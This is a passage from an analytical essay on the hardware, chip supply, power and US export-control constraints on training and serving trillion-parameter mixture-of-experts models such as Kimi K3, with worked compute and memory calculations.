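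Communication costs no time if the chip has enough other work to do while the data travels. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for this:

*C*/*B* ≤ *V*_comp/*V*_comm

*C* is the chip's peak computing speed in FLOP per second, and *B* is the bandwidth of its connection in bytes per second. *V*_comp is the amount of computation, and *V*_comm is the amount of data sent. The inequality means that sending the data takes no longer than the computation.

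For one token and one expert, both amounts are easy to work out. Let *h* be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *d* the expert's inner width. Each expert has three matrices of size *h* × *d*, which at two operations per entry makes 6*hd* operations. The token travels out in 8-bit numbers (*h* bytes) and the result returns in 16-bit numbers (2*h* bytes), for a total of 3*h*. Hence

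*C*/*B* ≤ 6*hd*/3*h* = 2*d* = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 FLOP per byte.

One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is thus enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and extra bandwidth brings little benefit. The number of experts per token does not affect this ratio, because each expert adds computation and traffic in the same proportion. Narrower experts lower the ratio. V4-Flash has experts 2,048 wide, so its limit is 4,096 operations per byte, and a design with very many narrow experts needs a faster network.

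*h* also cancels, so shortening the token's list doesn't make traffic easier to hide behind the routed experts' arithmetic. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that K3 halves the list from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the routed experts, and credits this with making a pool of 896 experts practical. This halves both the traffic and the experts' arithmetic, so with the same number formats K3 has the same limit as V4-Pro, 6,144. K3's gain in hiding traffic comes from work outside the routed experts, such as the shared experts, which still use the full width.

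The GPUs in the K2 cluster fell well short of this standard when communicating between servers. Each server had eight links of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. An H800 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so *C*/*B* was nearly 20,000, more than three times V4-Pro's limit. GPUs communicating within a GB200 rack just meet the limit. The rack's links carry 130 terabytes per second in total, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Kimi K2 Thinking Leads AI Breakthrough on NVIDIA Platform*, or about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU. At 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, the ratio is about 5,600. The same GPU communicating with another rack over a 400-gigabit link would have a ratio of 100,000.

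The formula uses peak speed, which real programs do not reach, and assumes that every token leaves its GPU. Developers can keep tokens within a server, or send them while the GPU computes attention. In DeepSeek's measurements, communication within an MoE layer took less time than computation. To overlap the two, its software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing on one group while the next group's tokens are still arriving. This made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as unfused software. However, *InfiX-V1* says that on clusters with limited bandwidth, other computation may not hide all of the communication delay.

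### The memory of one scale-up domain

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links fast enough for the chips to work almost as one, such as an eight-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argues that flagship models need a lot of memory in each domain to run efficiently. Another writer's essay, *token economics* (2026), argues more generally that computing power limits a model's active parameters, while the size of the scale-up domain limits its total parameters.

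The limit applies to generating text, both for customers and during reinforcement learning, where the model writes long answers and learns from their scores. Every expert has to be in memory. K3 uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token, but if a server generates one token for each of 200 users at once and the router spreads the tokens evenly, about 97% of those experts will be in use. The memory must also hold a cache for every conversation. In an earlier post, Nesov assumed that reasoning models write around 50,000 tokens per request and keep about 100,000 in the cache.

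Generation speed also matters, because the model must finish one token before starting the next. K3 has 92 MoE layers, each with a dispatch and a combine. At 60 tokens per second, that leaves 90 microseconds for each exchange and the computation that goes with it. Splitting the layers between domains avoids sending expert traffic across the slow network, but each token must then pass through the domains one after another. Reinforcement learning still works with a slow model, but a 50,000-token answer takes 14 minutes at 60 tokens per second and 42 minutes at 20.

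*token economics* adds that extra experts bring diminishing returns. It cites research in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matched a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, so storing many more parameters cut the number of active ones needed by a factor of about 3.5. If the gain is that small, it isn't worth slowing the model down to fit more experts.

If weights are stored in 4 bits and half the memory is reserved for caches, a domain can serve at most roughly one parameter per byte of HBM. That is about 1.1 trillion parameters for a server with eight H200 GPUs, 2.3 trillion for eight B300s, 13.8 trillion for a GB200 rack and 20.7 trillion for a GB300 rack.

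K3 is a good test because its weights are public. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. The parameter split calculated earlier gives the same total, with 2,724 billion routed parameters at 4.25 bits each (4 bits plus a shared scale factor) and 56 billion others at 16 bits. Eight B200 GPUs have only 1.54 terabytes of memory, so *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of the serving program vLLM, gives a minimum of 16 B200s. It also says that the model barely fits on eight B300s.

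The rough limit is not strict. Nvidia's *Kimi K3* deployment guide includes a 32-GPU H200 setup. Eight H200s have only 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so the model must span at least two servers.

Larger domains still help a great deal. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3*, recommends at least 64 accelerators in one high-bandwidth system for efficiency, many more than it takes to fit the model. GPUs in a larger domain can share one copy of the weights, which leaves more memory for the cache. By the figures in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 3 gigabytes of cache. A server with eight B300 GPUs has room for about 250 of these conversations after loading the weights, so nine servers could hold about 2,200. A GB300 rack has the same number of GPUs and the same total memory as the nine servers, but it stores one copy of the weights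 instead of nine, so it could hold about 6,400. Real systems would hold fewer because they also need working space.

Even when a model fits, its layout across chips affects how fast it runs. According to vLLM, splitting K3 by tensor parallelism gives each user fast answers but leaves little effective room for caches, while spreading its experts widely can slow each user down when the network is the bottleneck. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 configurations, with different server layouts, networks and ways of splitting the model. Communication accounted for 89.4% of the average completion time. The slowest configuration took 3.55 seconds and the fastest took 0.23, so a poor arrangement can matter far more than a modest difference in memory.

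A full pod of Ironwood, the generation of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) announced in 2025, connects 9,216 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.77 petabytes in total. The rough limit would allow a model of nearly 1,800 trillion parameters, so something other than pod memory must set the size of Google's models. Unlike in an Nvidia rack, each TPU connects directly only to its neighbors. Data for a distant chip passes through others on the way, so expert traffic gets slower as the group grows. But even 256 of the chips have 49 terabytes of memory, more than twice as much as a GB300 rack.

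Nesov concluded from this kind of difference that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind for serving models with trillions of parameters, and would stay behind until 2028 or 2029 for models with tens of trillions. He expected that OpenAI would be unable to serve a flagship model of competitive size without TPUs or another alternative to Nvidia's systems, except briefly in 2026. The hardware comparison is plausible, but the claim about OpenAI is hard to check while the sizes of the leading closed models are secret.

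In the format K3 uses, the weights of a ten-trillion-parameter model would take a little over 5 terabytes. One GB200 rack could hold them and still have more than 8 terabytes for caches, while it would take five H200 servers just to load the model.

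## The supply of chips, memory and power

The racks that can hold a ten-trillion-parameter model are hard to buy. Each of their GPUs needs silicon from the most advanced factories, special packaging and several stacks of HBM, all of which were scarce in 2026. The racks then need a building with enough electricity and cooling. A lab that has both the racks and the building must still decide how many of its chips to use for one large run, because it also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments.

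### From wafer to finished chip

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most leading AI chips from silicon wafers. Its newest production processes, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, were in short supply in September 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity, though Amazon's chip unit had recently obtained more. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that the gap between demand and capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026). Wei was promoting his own company, but its customers' behavior is consistent with his claim.

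TSMC then packages the chips using CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a layer with very fine wiring, which makes the memory fast. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" too (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028.

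TSMC can't make many more CoWoS packages with its existing machines, because more than 98% of the packages already come out usable, according to the May headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. To make more, it needs new equipment, which takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the wait at eight months.

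HBM comes from separate memory manufacturers. In June, *AI hands foundries pricing power* (Chen, 2026) predicted a prolonged shortage of both HBM and CoWoS. Racks also can't ship without networking and power-management chips, which are cheaper. The article describes demand spreading to these chips and filling older factories too.

The GPUs for one large training run would take very little of this output. If a wafer holds about 15 packages the size of Nvidia's current GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 6,700 wafers of CoWoS capacity, or about a day and a half of production at 130,000 wafers a month. The shortages limit how many chips exist and who gets them, but don't directly limit the size of a model.

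### Buildings and electricity

*xAI's Colossus 2*, an article by Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a data center with 200 megawatts of cooling can run about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the rack's other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 180 megawatts.

Many developers no longer rely only on the grid for power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas power that data centers plan to build for their own use, and another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants under construction on the grid, largely because of data centers. Some of the planned plants will never be built, but the plans are still good evidence that companies with money would rather buy generators than wait for grid power.

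Power could easily become the tighter limit as packaging capacity expands. At 15 packages per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month come to about 23 million packages a year. If all of them were large GPUs drawing 1.8 kilowatts each, they would need another 42 gigawatts of power every year. The real figure is lower because TSMC also packages smaller chips, but doubling CoWoS capacity would roughly double that figure.

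In late 2026, chip manufacturing is probably the limit on total AI computing, because TSMC is short of capacity even with its packaging lines running almost without waste. Wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are all in short supply, and public figures don't show which is scarcest. More CoWoS machines help only if there are enough processors and memory stacks to package. At a particular site, electricity may well arrive last.

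### How many chips one run needs

The number of days a run takes is

days = 6 × *N* × *D* / (*G* × *F* × 86,400)

where *N* and *D* are again the active parameters and training tokens, *G* is the number of GPUs and *F* the useful operations each performs per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

A ten-trillion-parameter model as sparse as Kimi K3 would have about 375 billion active parameters. On 40 trillion tokens, somewhat more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would need

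*C* ≈ 6 × (375 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 100,000 GPUs would take 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days, to perform 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That speed is realistic for GB300s. The test by Fan and colleagues works out at about 1.06 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, although it used only an eighth as many GPUs. The calculation assumes that nothing breaks, and it leaves out post-training.

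A lab can use fewer than 100,000 GPUs if it can wait longer. The last column of the table shows how many it would need to finish the same run in 90 days.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Days on 100,000 GPUs | GPUs for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 12,000 |
| 1.5% of parameters active | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 4,600 |
| 10% of parameters active | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 28 | 31,000 |
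| 200 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 52 | 58,000 |
| Half the useful speed | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 23,000 |
| 10% active, 200 trillion tokens, half speed | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 278 | 309,000 |
| Dense, 40 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 278 | 309,000 |

The base case needs about 160 racks for three months. Training on 200 trillion tokens would take five times as long and give the model 20 tokens per total parameter, about the same ratio as V4-Pro. If all three assumptions turn out badly, the run becomes as slow as one for a dense model.

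Older chips would also take longer. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assumes that Nvidia's H800 does useful work at 15 to 35% of its peak speed in pretraining, a share called utilization. At those rates, 100,000 H800s would take 30 to 70 days to complete the base case. At the analysis's assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, this would cost roughly $110 million to $510 million.

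Newer GPUs cost more per hour, but training takes fewer hours on them. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. In the investment newsletter *SpaceX*, robonomics calculates that this is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. The base case takes 25 million GPU-hours on current chips, which would cost about $290 million at that price.

### Chips owned and chips free for a run

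The first two columns below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the computing power that five leading labs use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The other two columns show how long the base-case run would take at 25% utilization, first on all of a lab's chips and then on 5% of them.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Days on all chips | Days on 5% |
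|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2.4 | 48 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.7 | 53 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3.5 | 71 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 4.2 | 85 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 6.9 | 137 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other work. The estimates are also a year old, and OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

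The 5% column estimates the share of its compute that a lab would normally give to final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. The best evidence for how the research half was used is Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. It found that the final training runs for models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, out of roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for things like experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Applying that one-tenth share to the research half gives 5% of total compute.

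Two smaller Chinese companies later disclosed their research spending when they went public, so Denain and Wu could repeat the analysis. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

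These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the useful arithmetic, because they keep their GPUs busy, while experiments leave GPUs idle between jobs or during debugging. The figures are also averages over a year. A lab that uses 10% of its research compute for final runs could be running them on a tenth of its research chips all year, or on all of them for five weeks. The low share therefore reflects how the lab chose to use its chips, and doesn't mean that 90% of them were unavailable for a final run.

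Reinforcement learning competes with pretraining for the same chips and uses them less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating text. If chip utilization is 5% during reinforcement learning and 25% during pretraining, each useful operation takes five times as much chip time. Reinforcement learning that needs a fifth as much arithmetic as pretraining would then occupy the cluster for just as long.

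Research budgets have also grown. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. A tenth of that would have covered the base-case run at any of the prices above.

### Colossus 2

xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, has been training its largest models at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The site shows how quickly a rich company can build, and why its total number of GPUs is a poor guide to how many are available for one model.

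The project started on March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a large warehouse. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at the site as of August 22, or about 200 megawatts of cooling. They noted that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much. xAI still had to raise the money for most of the GPUs, but Ontiveros and colleagues expected large-scale training there in early 2026. In May 2026, SpaceX stated in a securities filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" at the site.

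xAI had to improvise more to get electricity. Memphis residents had objected to gas turbines, so it bought a disused power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. By September 2025, seven 35-megawatt turbines were running there, with power lines to carry the electricity to Colossus 2. Solaris, which rented turbines to xAI, expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts operating for it by the second quarter of 2027. That is over two years after the warehouse purchase, far longer than the first halls took.

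By September 2026 the Colossus campus had 1.29 gigawatts of computing load and 670,000 AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). If this total includes the roughly 230,000 GPUs in the older Colossus 1, then Colossus 2 had about 440,000. But in June, at the time of the Google deal, robonomics had already put Colossus 2 at 550,000. Either the campus total leaves out Colossus 1 or one of the two figures is wrong.

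Other companies now lease much of this capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), by Cape Fear Advisors, traces the largest lease through both companies' filings. Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's prospectus of June 12 described a larger deal, for about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and 2 at $1.25 billion a month. By October, according to Anthropic's filing, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, to be paid once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

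In June, robonomics estimated that Anthropic and Google together had leased about 205,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, assuming that Anthropic had all of Colossus 1. Even if Colossus 2 had only 440,000 GPUs, that left 235,000 for SpaceX, enough to complete the base-case run in under five days. The October terms make the remainder much harder to estimate. If Anthropic's additional capacity costs as much per GPU as Google's, the extra $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 220,000 more GPUs, nearly all that remained of the September total. But SpaceX has been adding buildings, so it may have kept many more GPUs for itself.

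GPUs in different buildings also can't always be combined into one cluster. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Colossus 1 mixes H100s and H200s with newer GB200s. In data-parallel training, the faster GPUs would sit idle at every step until the slower ones finished, unless engineers gave the faster ones more work. The site was still valuable to a customer who could use it separately.

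SpaceX was building even faster by November 2026. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that one new building at Colossus 2 took about five months and another would take about four. But they identified only a little over 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's management for more than 9 gigawatts of planned data centers across all of SpaceX's sites. SpaceX was often still finding the electricity after construction had begun. It was also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, which can smooth out demand but don't generate power. They could carry the whole September load for about four and a half hours.

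### Do chip shortages prevent the largest models?

People often explain the absence of larger models by the shortage of chips. Written out, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI chips are in short supply.
2. The largest models need more chips than a lab can get for one run.
3. Labs would train those models if they had more chips.
4. So the shortage prevents the largest models.

Premise 1 was clearly true in 2026. Premise 2 is false for the richest labs if "the largest models" means sparse models with around ten trillion parameters. A year ago, all five labs in the table had enough chips to pretrain one in a week, or in two to five months using 5% of their capacity. The premise becomes true at larger sizes. A model with 100 trillion parameters, equally sparse and trained on ten times as much data, would need 100 times the compute, which would take 100,000 GPUs nearly three years.

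Premise 3 is doubtful even for SpaceX, which has rented out hundreds of thousands of GPUs while planning very large models of its own. Musk wrote in May that the short lease was "our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. SpaceX has therefore decided that some of its chips are worth more rented out than used in a bigger training run.

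The argument is stronger if the shortage works through prices. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of relatively expensive short-term compute in a single quarter because demand had exceeded its long-term supply. Much of its future capacity is also uncertain. Commitments worth $213.8 billion either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals or can be ended by one side, and Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. When compute is this scarce, a GPU used for pretraining can't serve a paying customer. The lab also has to budget for the experiments that precede the final run. If that run is only a tenth of research spending, a $290 million run could be part of a program costing about $3 billion. Scarcity may therefore lead a rich lab to choose a smaller model or to wait, even when it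 has enough chips for the larger one.

Premise 2 is much stronger for smaller companies. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year Denain and Wu studied, including about $27 million on final runs. At the prices they assume, the base-case run would have cost 4 to 19 times as much as those final runs. MiniMax spent less on research compute, $141 million. Neither company could have afforded a ten-trillion-parameter run without giving up most or all of its other research, even if enough chips had been for sale.

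These companies can try to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's efficient designs as an example, but notes that inventing such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether they still work at scale. Copying the leaders' methods takes less compute. Denain and Wu suggest that this could let a follower spend more of its budget on final runs, but their data cover only three companies, too few to confirm this.

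Outside the five big labs, a well-funded startup can rent enough chips for the base-case run, provided that its government and the chipmaker's allow the sale. Reflection AI, an American startup, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s, according to robonomics. At Google's price per GPU, that would cover about 18,000 of them, enough to finish the run in 58 days.

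## Export controls and training on Chinese-made chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a Chinese lab with Reflection AI's budget could not sign the same contract for Nvidia GB300s. The Chinese government has also limited purchases of the Nvidia chips that the United States allows. Yet Chinese labs have released the largest models of disclosed size. They used older Nvidia chips, rented foreign chips and model designs that need little computing per parameter. Chips made in China have so far played a smaller part in training.

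### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. An exporter needs a BIS license to send a controlled item to a restricted destination. BIS applies a presumption of denial to some items, meaning it will almost always refuse, and decides on others case by case against published conditions. The controls also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

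Whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,840. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

Since October 2023, the strictest controls have covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if the performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could replace one large chip with several small ones that each score below 4,800. A second, milder category of controls has lower cutoffs, including a TPP of 2,400.

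In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule restricts memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which every type of HBM then in production exceeded. Other rules restrict the machines that make advanced processors and memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes.

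The limits on finished chips affect what a lab can buy this year. The limits on HBM and chipmaking tools take longer to have an effect, but they determine how many chips Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers can offer instead.

### From the H800 to the H200

The first rules, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a high processing score and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally sell it to China, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on it. A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, as Mondaq describes, and Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 there.

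Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the milder category's cutoffs of 2,400 and 3.2. It had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, so it was poor for pretraining but good for generating text. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), though the thresholds had not changed in between.

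In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework, which never took effect in practice.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into law on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) summarizes the change. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell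 generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300, exceeds both.

The conditions published in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and required the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorized remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that an independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the product. The testing requirement was meant to raise revenue, because chips entering the country on their way to China owed a 25% tariff. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that this tariff gave the government the share of revenue that Trump had asked for.

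The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### China's own limits

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese government also required import licenses, and it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

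An allowance of 100,000 H200s is large. At 40% of their peak speed, they could complete the ten-trillion-parameter run calculated earlier, which needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 26 days. In this case, Beijing's policy restricted the supply of H200s in China more than Washington's did. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia.

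On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to the same article. China had already refused most deliveries, so this probably made little difference to the number of chips in Chinese data centers.

### Chips outside China

For years, Chinese labs could train remotely on chips they were not allowed to import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data center could therefore buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to a Chinese company without breaking US export rules.

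In guidance issued on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license even if it buys chips through a foreign subsidiary, wherever the chips are going. Quartz (2026) notes that this requirement dated from 2023, but that it had been unclear whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had managed to buy advanced chips anyway.

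In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of acquiring servers with GB300s and of using other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which quotes the accusation, reports that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). Acquiring the servers would have required a license, but BIS's earlier opinions suggest that renting time on someone else's might not have.

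In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight GPUs per server, that would be 256 GPUs, which would take about 11 years to complete the ten-trillion-parameter run. Even if the documents are genuine, they describe a cluster for serving customers or for post-training and reveal little about how Moonshot pretrained K3.

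### The Megaspeed case and the rule of November 2026

The best-documented investigation into diverted chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centers in Southeast Asia and rents computing power to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory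 to Malaysia.

Congress became involved in November 2026, when Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) announced on November 12 that three Republican committee chairmen had asked Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler to appear before Congress. Six days later, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee requested briefings. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's investigation and requested documents by December 1. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Nvidia contacted Commerce employees directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. Nvidia says it consults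 officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. None of these inquiries has established how many chips reached China, or whether any were used to train a large model.

A new BIS rule, effective November 19, 2026, then closed much of the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain American-owned customers. They also need a license to send chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count as one data center.

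The limit of twelve million TPP is equal to about 760 H200s or 300 GB200s. Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 3 × 10¹⁷ at 40% utilization. At that speed the ten-trillion-parameter run would take nine and a half years, which is too long to be practical. Kimi K2, which counted as very large in 2025 with a trillion parameters, would take only about 116 days.

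The rule is too recent to have affected any model discussed here. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals can be contested.

### What scarcity does to one run

Suppose that a Chinese lab owns 10,000 H800s and gives all of them to the ten-trillion-parameter run. If they achieve 40% of their 16-bit peak,

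days = (9 × 10²⁵) / (10,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 86,400) ≈ 263.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion operations per second | TPP | Days for 10,000 chips at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 1,760 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 12,500 | 334 |
| H800, H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 263 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 104 |

Assuming 40% of peak is slightly optimistic for the H800. DeepSeek reports that V3, its main model of late 2024, took 2.664 million H800-hours to pretrain on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. That comes to 343 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. At that rate, the ten-trillion-parameter run would take about 300 days.

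A run of nine or ten months is possible, but the lab can't use those GPUs for experiments or customers in the meantime. If researchers discover a better design in the third month, they have to abandon the run or finish an outdated model. Moonshot went from K3 to K3.1 Pro in only 99 days, and a competitor with 100,000 GB200s could do the same pretraining run in ten days and try again.

The same cluster could train a smaller model in much less time. With the number of tokens and the share of active parameters fixed, training time is proportional to total parameters, so each trillion takes about 26 days. In 90 days, 10,000 H800s could train a model with about 3.4 trillion total parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both smaller than that, so pretraining models of their size doesn't require a Blackwell cluster, though this isn't evidence that either was trained on H800s.

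### Getting more from each chip

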